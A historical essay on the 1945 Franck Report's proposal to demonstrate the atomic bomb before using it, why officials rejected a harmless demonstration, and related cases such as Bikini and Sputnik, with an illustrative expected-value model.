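# Demonstrating New Weapons to Force a Political Response: The Atomic Bomb, Sputnik and AI

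## What it means to demonstrate a weapon, and the argument for doing so

The best-known proposal to bring a weapon under control by showing it to the world dates from June 1945, a few weeks before the United States exploded its first atomic bomb. Germany had surrendered in May, but the war against Japan went on. The public, nearly all of Congress and most officials did not know about the bomb, and Harry Truman had learned the details only after he became president in April. On 11 June, seven scientists at the University of Chicago finished *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), which they wrote for the government about what the bomb would do to world politics. They described themselves as "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" to every nation. They suggested that the United States first demonstrate the bomb on a desert or a barren island, in front of representatives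 of the United Nations (then the name of the wartime alliance), and only afterwards decide whether to use it on Japan.

They faced a general problem. A few people know of a danger, but the people who could act on it do not, and telling them is forbidden or has not worked.

### The people and the dates

The Manhattan Project was the American programme, with British and Canadian help, to build atomic bombs during the Second World War. Wellerstein (2016), in *FDR and the bomb*, traces it to an exploratory committee on uranium, which President Franklin Roosevelt created after Albert Einstein wrote to him in August 1939. Roosevelt approved a larger effort in late 1941 and brought in the Army Corps of Engineers in mid-1942. General Leslie Groves commanded the project, which cost two billion dollars according to the War Department's (1945) release on the first explosion. Most of its workers did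 not know what it was for. Carr (2021), in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, mentions an Albuquerque builder whose 200 men worked thirty days at a stretch on the test site without learning its purpose.

Scientists and officials in Chicago, Los Alamos and Washington argued over how to reveal the bomb. At Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, the physicist James Franck chaired the committee of seven that wrote the June report. Leo Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg sat on the committee, and Eugene Rabinowitch drafted the text. At Los Alamos, in New Mexico, J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed and assembled the bombs.

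In Washington the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, formed the Interim Committee in early May 1945 to advise on the bomb's use in the war and on atomic policy after it. The Department of Energy's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb* lists the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant and the future Secretary of State James Byrnes among its members. Four physicists, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, advised the committee as its Scientific Panel. Compton also headed the Chicago laboratory, so he belonged to both sides of the argument. Groves had meanwhile set up a Target Committee of scientists and officers to recommend cities. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014), six uses of the bomb were under consideration that spring, from support for an invasion to an attack on a city without warning. Two were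 demonstrations, one before observers and one against a military target.

The events that followed run over twenty-two years.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July 1945 | The Manhattan Project explodes the first atomic bomb, at the Trinity site in New Mexico |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | American aircraft bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki; Japan surrenders on 14 August |
| June 1946 | The United States and the Soviet Union put rival plans for atomic control to the United Nations |
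| 1 and 25 July 1946 | The United States explodes two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| 1 March 1954 | Fallout from Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test, reaches inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat |
| 4 October 1957 | The Soviet Union launches Sputnik, the first artificial satellite |
| Autumn 1958 | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspend nuclear tests |
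| September 1961 | The Soviet Union resumes testing, and the United States follows within weeks |
| October 1962 | The Cuban missile crisis |
| 5 August 1963 | The three powers sign a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water |
| 27 January 1967 | The same three sign the Outer Space Treaty, which bars nuclear weapons from orbit |

### What counts as a demonstration

To demonstrate a weapon is to show a new capability to a chosen audience in order to change what that audience does. In 1945, people used the word "demonstration" for two different plans. A "technical demonstration" meant exploding the bomb where it would kill few people or none. Arthur Compton wrote of a "military demonstration", which meant using it on a real target partly so that the world would see the effect. Some people wanted a demonstration to make Japan surrender, and others wanted it to persuade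 governments to accept international control, meaning rules or an authority that would bind every state and could check compliance. An explosion that helped achieve one of these aims might not help achieve the other.

A test is a trial to find out if a device works, whether or not outsiders see it. *Discovery experiments and demonstration experiments* (Berry and Popescu, 2023) makes a similar distinction in physics, between experiments whose result nobody knows beforehand and those meant to confirm a result that settled theory already predicts. Berry and Popescu write that if a demonstration experiment fails, somebody conducted it wrongly, and physicists repeat it until it comes out right. Similarly, anyone who invites foreign observers to watch a bomb should already be fairly sure that it works, but if it fails in front of them, the failure has political effects that a later success may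 not undo.

Trinity was a test by this standard. Its director, Kenneth Bainbridge, thought a trial was essential because the step from theory and partial experiments to a working bomb was so large. Carr writes that one senior physicist supposedly bet at one point that the yield would be zero.

First use in war is harder to distinguish from demonstration, because an attack can have both a military aim and an audience. The economist Thomas Schelling thought the audience mattered more at Hiroshima. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, he writes that the power to hurt is "often communicated by some performance of it", and he names the bomb's political target as "the survivors in Tokyo". He adds that people under threat must know what the other side wants from them and believe that they will escape the harm if they comply, because otherwise they are frightened but have no reason to do so.

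A rival's surprise achievement can alarm a country as much as any deliberate demonstration, though the rival may not have intended this. An accident is not meant to show anything, but it is a warning shot if it does limited harm and alerts people to a larger danger. The fallout from the Bravo test in 1954 is the clearest example from these years.

Four questions separate the main cases: who showed the thing, to whom, whether they meant to, and what they offered along with it.

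| Event | Who showed it | To whom | On purpose? | Offer attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity, 1945 | The Manhattan Project | Its own people | No; the Army hid it | None |
| Hiroshima, 1945 | The United States government | Japan's leaders, and through the press everyone else | Yes, alongside a military aim | To Japan, surrender or worse; to other states, very little |
| Bikini, 1946 | The United States Navy and Army | Reporters and foreign observers | Yes, alongside a naval test | None in the invitation |
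| Sputnik, 1957 | The Soviet Union | The whole world | The launch, yes; the shock, apparently not | None |

More than 400 official spectators watched the Trinity test, all of them on project business. The planners chose four in the morning so that people living nearby would be asleep, and they prepared a press release about an exploding ammunition dump. A storm delayed the test until half past five, and people saw and felt the explosion across a wide region. The Associated Press ran the cover story the next day. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, had suggested to the Interim Committee that it invite two Soviet scientists to watch. If they had attended, the same explosion would have been a demonstration, or something close to one.

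The Target Committee wanted the first use of the atomic bomb to have the greatest psychological effect on Japan and to be "sufficiently spectacular" for other countries to grasp the weapon's importance. On the day of the Hiroshima bombing, Truman warned the Japanese to expect "a rain of ruin from the air" if they kept refusing the surrender terms that the Allies had issued at Potsdam in July, as the Otago Daily Times reported from Washington in *'Rain of ruin from the air' on Japan*. He told other countries much less. In *White House Press Release on Hiroshima*, Truman (1945) kept the production methods secret, proposed a commission to control atomic power inside the United States, and promised to think further about how it might help keep the peace.

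The Bikini explosions were the first nuclear tests that a government announced beforehand and invited people to watch, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Operation Crossroads* (2014). The Navy wanted to know what atomic bombs did to ships, but it also had 131 correspondents from seven countries on board one vessel, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Operation Crossroads Bikini Atoll*. In its *Circular telegram* (1946), the State Department asked each other member of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, the body then discussing control of the bomb, to send two observers and a journalist, but said the test was "not a combined or international operation". The Manhattan Project's own report, quoted by the National Security Archive (2016), called Bikini "the most publicly advertised secret test ever conducted", and this mixture of publicity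 and secrecy is why it fits no single category.

Sputnik fits the definition worst. In The Daily Herald's *Scientists reveal secrets behind space shot that rocked world*, Nikita Khrushchev's son Sergei recalled that he and his father listened to the satellite's beeping and then went to bed. They thought it was "just yet another accomplishment" of Soviet science. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, ran only a short notice about the launch, deep inside the paper. According to NASA, the story didn't fill the front page until a day later, when *Pravda* could lead with congratulations from an American scientist.

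The Chicago scientists wanted a demonstration with an international audience, no victims, and an American promise to give up the weapon if others would join in supervising it. No government has tried that, so the evidence about their proposal is indirect and comes from cases that share only some of its features.

### The demonstration argument

Somebody who wants to show a dangerous capability so that governments will control it has to believe four things:

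1. Words have not moved those who decide.
2. Seeing the capability will convince them.
3. Once convinced, they will choose restraint or joint control over a race.
4. The gain exceeds the cost of building the thing and of what showing it gives away.

Together these premises make up the demonstration argument. Some AI developers now reason this way about showing what their own models can do.

The first premise, that words have failed, is stronger for some audiences than others, because secrecy limited who could hear the warnings. The Franck Report carried a stamp forbidding its disclosure under the Espionage Act, so its signers could not take their case to Congress or the newspapers. The few officials who knew about the bomb were aware of the danger. Weeks before anyone had seen an atomic explosion, Stimson told the Interim Committee that the bomb could become "a Frankenstein which would eat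 us up", and he told Truman in June that the members generally favoured international agreements to publish nuclear research and set up inspections. The premise therefore looks weak for these officials. It was stronger for the public and foreign governments, although nobody had yet tried words with them.

An audience judges a demonstration by what it can see and feel, so even an atomic explosion can fail to convince the people watching. At the first Bikini test, reporters were twenty miles away, too far to feel the shock wave, and they treated the bomb as nearly a dud. A few weeks later, a secret report by the military's evaluation board concluded that radiation would have killed everyone aboard the ships within a mile.

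The argument depends mostly on the assumption that governments convinced of a weapon's power will agree to restrain it. A government that has just learned how powerful a weapon is has reason to want it controlled, but also to want one of its own, and the demonstration does not determine which it will choose. Franck and his colleagues thought that only mutual distrust stood in the way of an agreement. They also expected that, without one, the arms race would begin in earnest "not later than the morning after our first demonstration".

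Schelling's account of threats suggests why distrust is so hard to overcome. In ordinary coercion, the party demonstrating the weapon is the source of the harm, and the audience can avoid that harm by giving in. Advocates of demonstration want the audience to fear the technology in anyone's hands, including the demonstrator's. A foreign observer can tell the two kinds of demonstration apart only by the offer that comes with the explosion, and has to decide whether to believe it.

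Demonstrating a weapon also has drawbacks. It gives rivals proof of feasibility, meaning they learn that the weapon works even if they learn nothing about how, and it may shorten the demonstrator's lead, the time a rival would need to catch up. Franck and colleagues guessed that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw level. Industrialists from the project gave the Interim Committee a range of three to ten years for the Soviet Union, which tested a bomb four years after Trinity. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, describe a trade-off that states regularly face between showing a secret capability for political advantage and hiding it to keep it useful in war. They find that states are more likely to show a capability when it can potentially be duplicated and when the adversary may be unable to counter it.

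The argument for a demonstration also has to account for the cost of building the weapon. The scientists in 1945 were in an unusual position because the money was already spent. They had pressed for the bomb out of fear that Germany would get one first, and were now deciding what to do with a weapon that was nearly finished. Building something dangerous in order to demonstrate it is harder to justify, because the danger created by its existence counts against building it.

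## The Franck Report's case for showing the bomb before using it

James Franck's committee had little more than a week to write its report. Compton briefed the Chicago staff on the Interim Committee's findings on 2 June 1945, according to *The Manhattan Project*, and by 11 June the seven scientists had sixteen pages ready for the Secretary of War. Some of the report's ideas were older. Eilbert (2025), in *Nucleonics*, describes an earlier Chicago committee under the metallurgist Zay Jeffries, who wrote in July 1944 that nobody could stop the world's scientists from taking up nuclear research "feverishly" after the war.

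By June 1945 the bomb was nearly ready, and Franck's committee had to ask how the world should first learn of it. Rabinowitch later credited Franck and Szilard with the emphasis on not using it in Japan. The committee advised that if nations could agree to control the weapon, the United States should show them the bomb and offer to renounce it. Otherwise, it should put off showing the bomb to anyone.

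### Why the United States could not protect itself alone

Franck and colleagues first considered how the United States might stay safe without an agreement, because a government that felt safe on its own would have little reason to give up a winning weapon. They argued that secrecy, the obvious option, would not protect it for long. British scientists knew nearly everything except some engineering processes, and the French had enough background to catch up quickly on the basic science. The Russians had understood the main facts by 1940 and could retrace the American steps within a few years. After the war, the project's own scientists would scatter to universities and continue working on closely related problems. Secretary of War Stimson (1945) had taken much the same view on 25 April, telling Truman in *Memorandum discussed with the President* that no other nation could reach the American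 position for some years, but that the United States was practically certain to lose its monopoly eventually.

Cornering the world's uranium looked more promising, because friendly powers controlled the largest known deposits. Wellerstein (2012) writes in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* that General Groves thought controlling the ores would do more than secrecy to preserve an American monopoly, and that he was secretly trying to secure supplies of thorium as well. The committee doubted that this would work, because the old mines in Czechoslovakia lay outside Western control and the Soviet Union was already mining radium, which occurs in uranium ore. The Soviet Union also had a fifth of the world's land, so it probably had large undiscovered reserves. Mines in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet zone of Germany later supplied much of the uranium for the early Soviet programme.

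The remaining option was to rely on industrial superiority. Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, had written in April that the country's future would be much safer if it kept its lead in atomic weapons. Franck's committee argued that more and better bombs would not stop a surprise attack and might even provoke one, since a weaker rival who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first. They estimated that ten tons of atomic explosives could destroy all the industry and most of the people in an area of 500 square miles, and thought it would be easy to pick out a hundred areas of five square miles each in American cities whose loss would cripple the country. The only defence they could think of, short of an agreement, was to move industry and people out of the big cities until no area of 500 square miles was worth attacking. They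 knew how hard that would be, and said they raised it to show the alternative to an agreement.

The argument about industry has held up less well than the arguments about secrecy and uranium. The committee gave little weight to retaliation, because American bombs would have to be flown to an enemy with dispersed factories. By the 1960s both superpowers had missiles and submarines that could strike back after a surprise attack, and neither attacked the other. But this was not the security Groves had in mind, because each country's safety depended on the other's restraint.

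### If nations could agree: show the bomb and offer to renounce it

The committee believed that every great power would dread a nuclear war and that only distrust prevented an agreement, so anything that affected trust mattered a great deal. In a sentence that the Army later cut, Franck and colleagues wrote that the way the United States first revealed the weapon was of "great, perhaps fateful importance".

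The Franck Report predicted that an attack without warning would do lasting harm, because a country that had secretly built a weapon as indiscriminate as the German rockets and "a million times more destructive" would have trouble persuading anyone that it sincerely wanted to abolish such weapons. Another sentence expressed the fear that other nations would come to see the United States as "a nascent Germany". The Army blacked out that sentence so heavily that Wellerstein could read it only on an original copy in the National Archives, and he is still unsure of the word "nascent". According to the National Security Archive's summary of the historian Martin Sherwin's view, both Truman's advisers and the Chicago scientists expected the bomb to shock the Soviet Union. The advisers hoped the shock would be useful, but the scientists thought it would ruin the chance of cooperation.

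A demonstration in front of representatives of all the United Nations would have proved that the weapon worked. Holding it back in the middle of a war would also have been some evidence of American intentions, and better evidence than a speech, because it meant giving up a military advantage. But a suspicious observer could have thought the Americans held back because they had only one or two bombs, or because they wanted to be thanked for sparing a country they had already nearly beaten.

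The explosion therefore had to come with an offer. The committee drafted words that America might use: "You see what weapon we had but did not use." In the original text, the United States then declares itself ready to renounce future use of the bomb and to work out with other nations how to supervise it. In the version that Franck and colleagues published in 1946, the United States will renounce the bomb only if other nations do the same and accept effective control. The original wording would have shown more good faith because it offers more and asks for less, though a government would be more likely to sign the later version. Without either offer, Soviet observers would have learned that their ally could destroy Moscow and would have had no reason to think that it wouldn't.

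The committee also had to show that control was feasible, since no nation could stake its existence on "trust into other nations' signatures". The Franck Report sketched two systems. In the first, an international board would station agents at the mines and ration uranium, so that no country had enough to separate bomb material on a large scale. This was simple, but it would also rule out nuclear power. In the second, countries could mine as much as they liked, and the board would keep account of every pound. To stop countries from stockpiling pure bomb material, the board could require them to dilute it with other isotopes. A country that cheated would then need two or three years to develop a way to purify it again. Any attempt to obstruct the inspectors would count as leaving the agreement. The report did not say whether the United States would stop making bombs before or after inspectors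 reached Soviet mines.

The committee thought Americans would accept restraint, and cited poison gas as evidence. The United States had large stocks of gas and had not used them, and recent polls showed that the public would disapprove of using gas even if it shortened the war with Japan. Franck himself had helped Germany develop defences against gas in the First World War (von Hippel 2010, *James Franck*). The comparison also gave the committee an answer to people who said Congress would want a two-billion-dollar bomb used on an enemy, since voters could understand keeping a weapon only for an extreme emergency. This was a reasonable guess about voters who had not yet heard of the bomb, but the comparison had a weakness, because other countries could retaliate with gas and none could retaliate with an atomic bomb in 1945.

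The committee did not rule out bombing Japan. It wrote that after a demonstration, the United States might use the weapon there if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum to surrender or to evacuate a certain region. Kirstein (2001), in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, stresses this passage, arguing that Compton, George Harrison (Stimson's deputy on the Interim Committee) and many later historians turned a conditional objection into an absolute one. He is right that the objection was conditional, but the condition creates a problem the committee did not discuss. The offer was supposed to win trust because America had the bomb and had not used it. If the Americans had then asked the same observers to approve an attack on a city, the offer would have been much less convincing.

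### If they could not agree: say nothing for as long as possible

Franck and colleagues then considered what would happen if they were wrong about the chances of agreement. An arms race would follow whatever the United States did, and the country would benefit from starting it as late as possible and with the largest possible lead.

The original text gives a timetable for this that the published version lacks. The project had taken about three years to complete what the committee called the first stage, making explosives from the rare isotope uranium-235. It was about to begin a second stage, converting common uranium and thorium into bomb material. This could give the country "a really substantial stockpile" in five or six years, and the committee did not want an arms race to start before then. Until a demonstration took place, other nations would have to decide whether to spend enormous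 sums on a weapon without knowing that the "thing does work". They would enter the race "only reluctantly, on the basis of guesswork".

The committee introduced this reasoning as an argument against bombing Hiroshima, but it counts equally against an explosion on a desert island with no victims. The committee acknowledged this in its summary, writing that if the chances of international control of nuclear weapons were slight, "even their early demonstration may be contrary to the interests of this country". The Franck Report is the best-known proposal to demonstrate the bomb, but it also contains a strong argument for keeping it secret.

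The scientists were not sure of this argument. They worried that Congress might refuse to fund years of further work on something it had never seen, which would waste the time gained. News might also leak and set off the race anyway, while the United States stood still. A country caught building such a weapon in secret would look more sinister than one that had announced it. The published text adds that other governments might already have some idea of what the Americans had achieved, in which case silence would only create suspicion. The scientists' colleagues continued to disagree. According to Kirstein, Szilard wrote to Compton on 19 July that the signers of his petition to the president differed about timing, and that some of them feared delay would look like concealment.

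### The choice as a small calculation

A small model makes the connection between the two halves of the advice clearer. It is a reconstruction with invented numbers, and the committee wrote nothing like it. Let p be the chance that a demonstration leads to agreement, and let A be what agreement is worth. If no agreement follows, the demonstration has merely started the arms race sooner, at a cost of D. Staying silent counts as zero, which stands for a later race and no agreement. On average, a demonstration is then worth

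pA − (1 − p)D

and this is more than zero when

p > D / (A + D).

If the value of an agreement (A) is 10 and the harm from an earlier arms race (D) is 2, demonstrating the bomb is worthwhile when the chance of agreement is better than one in six. A demonstration can therefore be worthwhile even if the talks will probably fail. Different assumptions would give a different threshold.

| Assumption | Chance of agreement needed |
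|---|---|
| A = 10, D = 2 | 1 in 6 |
| An earlier race costs as much as agreement is worth (D = 10) | 1 in 2 |
| Silence leaves a one-in-ten chance of agreement later on | 1 in 4 |
| There is an even chance that rivals already know the bomb works, which halves the expected cost (D = 1) | 1 in 11 |

The one-in-four case comes from a remark in the committee's summary that a larger lead would strengthen the American position in "any later attempt at international agreement". Keeping the bomb secret would not rule out international control later, so a demonstration has to offer more than later talks from a stronger position would. The one-in-eleven case follows from the committee's worry about leaks, because secrecy has little value if rivals already know about the bomb.

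The offer of renunciation affects p, the chance that the demonstration leads to agreement. Suppose that chance is 30 per cent with a believable offer and 5 per cent for the same demonstration without one. If A is 10 and D is 2, the demonstration gains 1.6 on average with the offer and loses 1.4 without it.

In 1945, p would have been higher if engineers on both sides had thought the inspection system workable, and if the United States had told the Soviet government about the bomb beforehand, so that the demonstration did not come as a surprise. Endorsement by Congress would also have helped, since the officials making the offer might be out of office by the time it took effect. The chance would have been lower if the American government had refused to let foreign inspectors into its own plants, or if Soviet leaders cared less about the danger of nuclear war than about being the only great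 power without the weapon. The Franck Report passes over this last possibility quickly. It assumes that Russia would "shudder" at the thought of losing Moscow and Leningrad, and treats this only as a reason for Russia to want control.

The model compares a demonstration with keeping the bomb secret, but in June 1945 the government was preparing to bomb a Japanese city within weeks, which would also reveal the weapon. The harm from starting the race early would then arise either way. If M is the setback that delay would cause in the war with Japan, a demonstration is better than an attack when it improves the chance of agreement by more than M / (A + D). With M at 1, that threshold is one in twelve, or about eight percentage points. The committee believed that a surprise attack could easily destroy any chance of agreement, so it considered the improvement large. It also thought M was small,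 because it doubted that the first bombs would be powerful enough to break Japanese resistance.

### How the forecasts turned out

The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima, so the committee's guess of three or four years was nearly right. The date gives less support to the committee's reasoning, because the committee expected Soviet scientists to retrace American steps from common knowledge and their own experience, whereas spies had given them a description of the American design. Britain, whose scientists knew far more about the project, took until 1952, and France until 1960.

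The forecast of eight to ten years to draw even was badly wrong about the number of weapons but nearly right about the kind. By the usual estimates, the United States had about 2,400 nuclear weapons in 1955 and the Soviet Union about 200, and the Soviet total did not pass the American one until the late 1970s. But the Soviet Union tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955, only three years after the United States. The committee's own argument suggests that the gap in numbers mattered less than it seems to. The committee had counted a hundred American targets, and 200 bombs were more than enough for those if Soviet aircraft could get them there.

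The Franck Report was less accurate about the bomb itself. Its original text expects an explosion equal to 20,000 tons of TNT "ten years hence", from perhaps 20 kilograms of material, 6 per cent of which would undergo fission. The Trinity test released about that much energy five weeks after the report. Groves had already told Stimson in April to expect between 5,000 and 20,000 tons. The Chicago laboratory made bomb material but did not design bombs, so its scientists were judging a weapon that others were designing. Their low opinion of the first bombs was one of their reasons for thinking that an attack on Japan would gain little.

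### Delivery, censorship and publication

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, an aide lied to him that Stimson was out of town, so he gave it to an assistant, and it is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw it. Compton forwarded it with a covering letter in which he disagreed with it. On 26 June, ten days after the Scientific Panel had advised against a demonstration, Harrison summarised the scientists' objections for Stimson. Kirstein complains that Harrison wrongly described the scientists as opposed to using the bomb against any enemy "at this time". This criticism seems harsh, since they did oppose using it at that time, but Harrison's memorandum left out that they would accept its use later under certain conditions.

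Vaynman (2005), in *Nuclear Time Capsule*, writes that neither the Interim Committee nor its panel seriously considered the report's proposals for international control. Officials were separately discussing inspection and shared research, so they neglected the report more than the subject. The Chicago scientists who wrote it heard nothing, and Rabinowitch remembered feeling "surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall".

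In January 1946 he asked the Army to declassify the report. Congress was then deciding whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy, and the Chicago scientists were campaigning for civilian control. The Army agreed in February on condition that eight changes were made, which Wellerstein lists. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Rabinowitch had helped to found, printed the censored text on 1 May. Kutchesfahani (2020) writes in *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan* that its publication there made the report the founding document of nuclear arms control.

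Some of the changes protected technical information. The Army removed references to thorium and changed "a million times more destructive" to "a thousand", probably because readers might have inferred the hydrogen bomb from the larger figure. Wellerstein can see no technical purpose for other changes. For example, the scientists had written that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone", and the Army replaced those words with a milder phrase about military tactics.

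The two texts also differ in ways that are not on the Army's list. The published version omits the doubt that the first bombs could break Japan's will, which would have read oddly after the surrender. It describes a yield of 20,000 tons as currently possible and corrects the area of the United States from six million square miles to three million. It also omits the timetable for the second stage, although the Army had listed only the word "thorium" there. Nobody has established who made these changes. Eilbert quotes a copy from Franck's papers, dated 12 June 1945, in which the sentence about the desert island already has nearly the published wording. The committee may therefore have made some of the revisions before anyone had seen an atomic explosion.

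The Army also cut the closing appeal, in which the scientists asked the government to treat the use of the bomb as a question of long-range national policy and to aim that policy chiefly at an agreement on international control.

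## Why officials rejected a harmless demonstration

When Franck took the Chicago report to Washington on 12 June, the officials advising on the bomb had already turned down a demonstration. Ernest Lawrence had suggested one to the Interim Committee on 31 May, hoping it would persuade the Japanese to surrender, but the members dropped the idea after discussing it at lunch. After the Chicago report arrived, Stimson asked Lawrence and the other three physicists on the Scientific Panel for a written opinion. They replied on 16 June that they could propose no harmless demonstration likely to end the war.

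These officials doubted the second premise of the demonstration argument, that seeing a capability will convince decision-makers. But they were thinking of Japan's leaders, while Franck's committee had been thinking mostly of the other Allies.

### Lawrence's suggestion

*The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) lists the official notes of the 31 May meeting, which cover the sessions before and after lunch. Historians know about the lunch itself only from later accounts.

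*Did Lawrence doubt the bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) quotes the earliest of these accounts, which are two letters. On 9 August, the day of the Nagasaki bombing, the physicist Karl Darrow wrote to his friend Lawrence to record what Lawrence had told him. In Darrow's version, Lawrence had argued for about an hour for showing the Japanese the bomb in some "innocuous but striking manner" before killing many people with it. Stimson refused on the grounds that the bomb would not kill many more people than the fire raids on Japanese cities already had, and that a harmless display would have no effect on the Japanese.

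Lawrence answered Darrow on 17 August, after Japan had surrendered. He wrote that Darrow had the facts essentially straight but had exaggerated the length of the discussion. Lawrence had made the proposal briefly in the morning, Byrnes had asked him about it at lunch, and they had discussed it for perhaps ten minutes. Oppenheimer, Groves and others had felt that the only way to demonstrate the bomb was to attack real buildings. Lawrence was inclined to think they had been right, since two bombs had ended the war.

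Both men had reasons to slant their accounts. Darrow expected the public to turn on physicists one day, and wanted proof that a famous one had tried to arrange a harmless display. Lawrence was writing after a victory that he credited to the bomb. Wellerstein suspects that the truth lies between the two accounts. Both men agree in their letters that Lawrence proposed a demonstration in May, but the letters are not evidence that he opposed the panel's June report, which carried his name. That claim rests on Arthur Compton's 1956 memoir, in which Lawrence is the last of the four panel members to give way.

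In his public defence of the bombing, *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, Stimson (1947) wrote that the committee had "carefully considered" a demonstration in an uninhabited area. That overstates a ten-minute discussion over lunch. The committee's opinion may not have mattered much, though. In *Oral History Interview with R. Gordon Arneson* (Johnson, 1989), Arneson, the committee's secretary, said that Stimson did not ask the members whether to use the bomb, because he regarded that as a question for himself and General Marshall. On 1 June they still recommended using it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, and Stimson wrote that he had independently come to similar conclusions.

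### The four objections

Atomic Archive's *The Interim Committee Report* gives four reasons why officials decided at lunch against a harmless demonstration. The bomb might be a dud, the Japanese might move American prisoners to the site, they might shoot down the aircraft, and the weapon would lose its shock value.

Stimson gave most weight to the risk of a dud. He thought nothing would have done more harm to the effort to obtain a surrender than a warning or demonstration followed by a bomb that failed. Even a successful Trinity test in New Mexico would not remove that risk. The test bomb would sit on a tower, so the test could not try out the complicated mechanism needed to explode a bomb at a set height after an aircraft dropped it. This was a good argument against announcing a drop over Japan, but a weaker one against a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, where the bomb could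 also stand on a tower. The committee also confirmed its decision on 21 June, more than three weeks before Trinity, when doubts about whether the plutonium bomb would work at all were greatest.

Byrnes raised the objection about prisoners. The historian Louis Morton, writing in Foreign Affairs (1957), quotes Byrnes's fear that the Japanese "might bring our boys who were prisoners of war to that area", which they could do only if they knew the place in advance. Attacking a city carried a similar risk, since Japan held prisoners in and around several cities. According to *The Manhattan Project*, planners put Hiroshima first on the list partly because they believed it might be the only main target without American prisoners nearby. But *American Victims of the Atomic Bombing of Hiroshima* describes how the Japanese shot down two American bombers, the *Lonesome Lady* and the *Taloa*, that attacked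 a battleship at nearby Kure in late July, and were holding some of the crew in Hiroshima when the bomb fell.

The danger to the aircraft also depended on whether the Americans gave a warning. According to Stimson, by July the Japanese air force could do little except mount suicide attacks. A single bomber arriving unannounced would run no more risk flying to Tokyo Bay than to Hiroshima, but if the Americans announced the time and place, the defenders could gather whatever forces they had left.

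Only the last objection bears directly on whether a display can convince. Stimson believed that the emperor and his military advisers would surrender only after "a tremendous shock" that proved the United States could destroy the empire. An announcement would give them time to prepare an explanation, and an explosion that hurt nobody might seem to confirm it. Stimson may have been right about the Japanese government, but the plan for Allied observers did not involve shocking them. They were supposed to go home, report what they had seen and discuss inspection.

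How far each objection holds depends on the site and on whether anybody announces the explosion.

| Objection | Announced burst over Japan | Unannounced burst over Japan | Burst on American-held ground before invited observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bomb fails | Strong: the failure is public | Weaker: few people learn of it, though Japan might recover the bomb | Moderate: a tower avoids the untried drop, but the observers see any failure |
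| Japan moves prisoners to the site | Strong | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Japan shoots down the aircraft | Strong | No worse than on any raid | Does not apply |
| The shock is lost | Strong | Partly: the surprise remains, without the destruction | Strong if the aim is surrender, weak if it is an agreement on control |

An unannounced explosion avoids most of these problems, but no particular audience is watching. The officials' objections are weakest against the Franck proposal, which is in the last column.

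Stimson added that "we had no bombs to waste". The United States expected to have two ready by early August, and Groves, in Morton's account, thought it would take two to end the war. But more were on the way. In April Groves had told Stimson to expect one plutonium bomb every ten days from the latter part of August, or about seven more before the planned invasion of Japan on 1 November. The third bomb was in fact due around 17 August. Using one of the first two for a demonstration would therefore have caused a delay of a week or two rather than a lasting shortage. The delay still mattered, because the war was killing people every day.

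Officials could also have demonstrated the bomb without using one from the stock, by letting Soviet scientists watch the Trinity test, as Marshall had suggested. However, the scientists would have been watching an untested device.

### The Scientific Panel answers a different question

In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) reported that their fellow scientists disagreed about whether to demonstrate the bomb or use it militarily. Some wanted a technical demonstration because they hoped to outlaw atomic weapons and feared that using them now would weaken America's position in later negotiations. Others wanted immediate military use to save American lives. They believed this would also improve international prospects, since they cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon. The panel felt closer to the second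 group. It could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

*Why the United States Did Not Demonstrate the Bomb's Power* (Yoshida and von Hippel, 2016) points out that the panel had changed the audience from the Allies, whom Franck had hoped to win over to international control, to the Japanese government. The panel rejected the idea because it did not expect a demonstration to make Japan surrender, but the Chicago scientists had not set that as the criterion.

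The discussion had already turned from international control to the war with Japan before Compton and the others gave their answer. Lawrence's suggestion in May had been about Japan, and Stimson had asked the panel about the "initial use" of the weapon in the middle of a war. The panel members described the Chicago group's aim fairly, but they gave no reasons for thinking that an attack would improve the prospects for peace. They also did not ask how Soviet or French observers might react to a harmless explosion and an offer to give up the bomb. Their answer is therefore evidence of what four well-informed physicists thought would end the war, but it has little bearing on whether a demonstration could have led to international control.

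The panel's view is not strong evidence about the war either. The panel disclaimed any "special competence" in political, social and military problems. Oppenheimer later testified, in a passage that Morton quotes, that they "didn't know beans about the military situation", including whether an invasion was inevitable or whether something else might make the Japanese surrender.

The panel's first recommendation has received much less attention. Compton and colleagues advised the government to tell Britain, Russia, France and China, before using the bomb, that it had made considerable progress on atomic weapons and might use them in the war. The government would also say that it welcomed suggestions on how to cooperate so that the work would improve international relations. This advice kept part of what Franck wanted without an explosion, since it would have informed the Soviet government about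 the bomb before the bombing of Hiroshima and invited it to talk.

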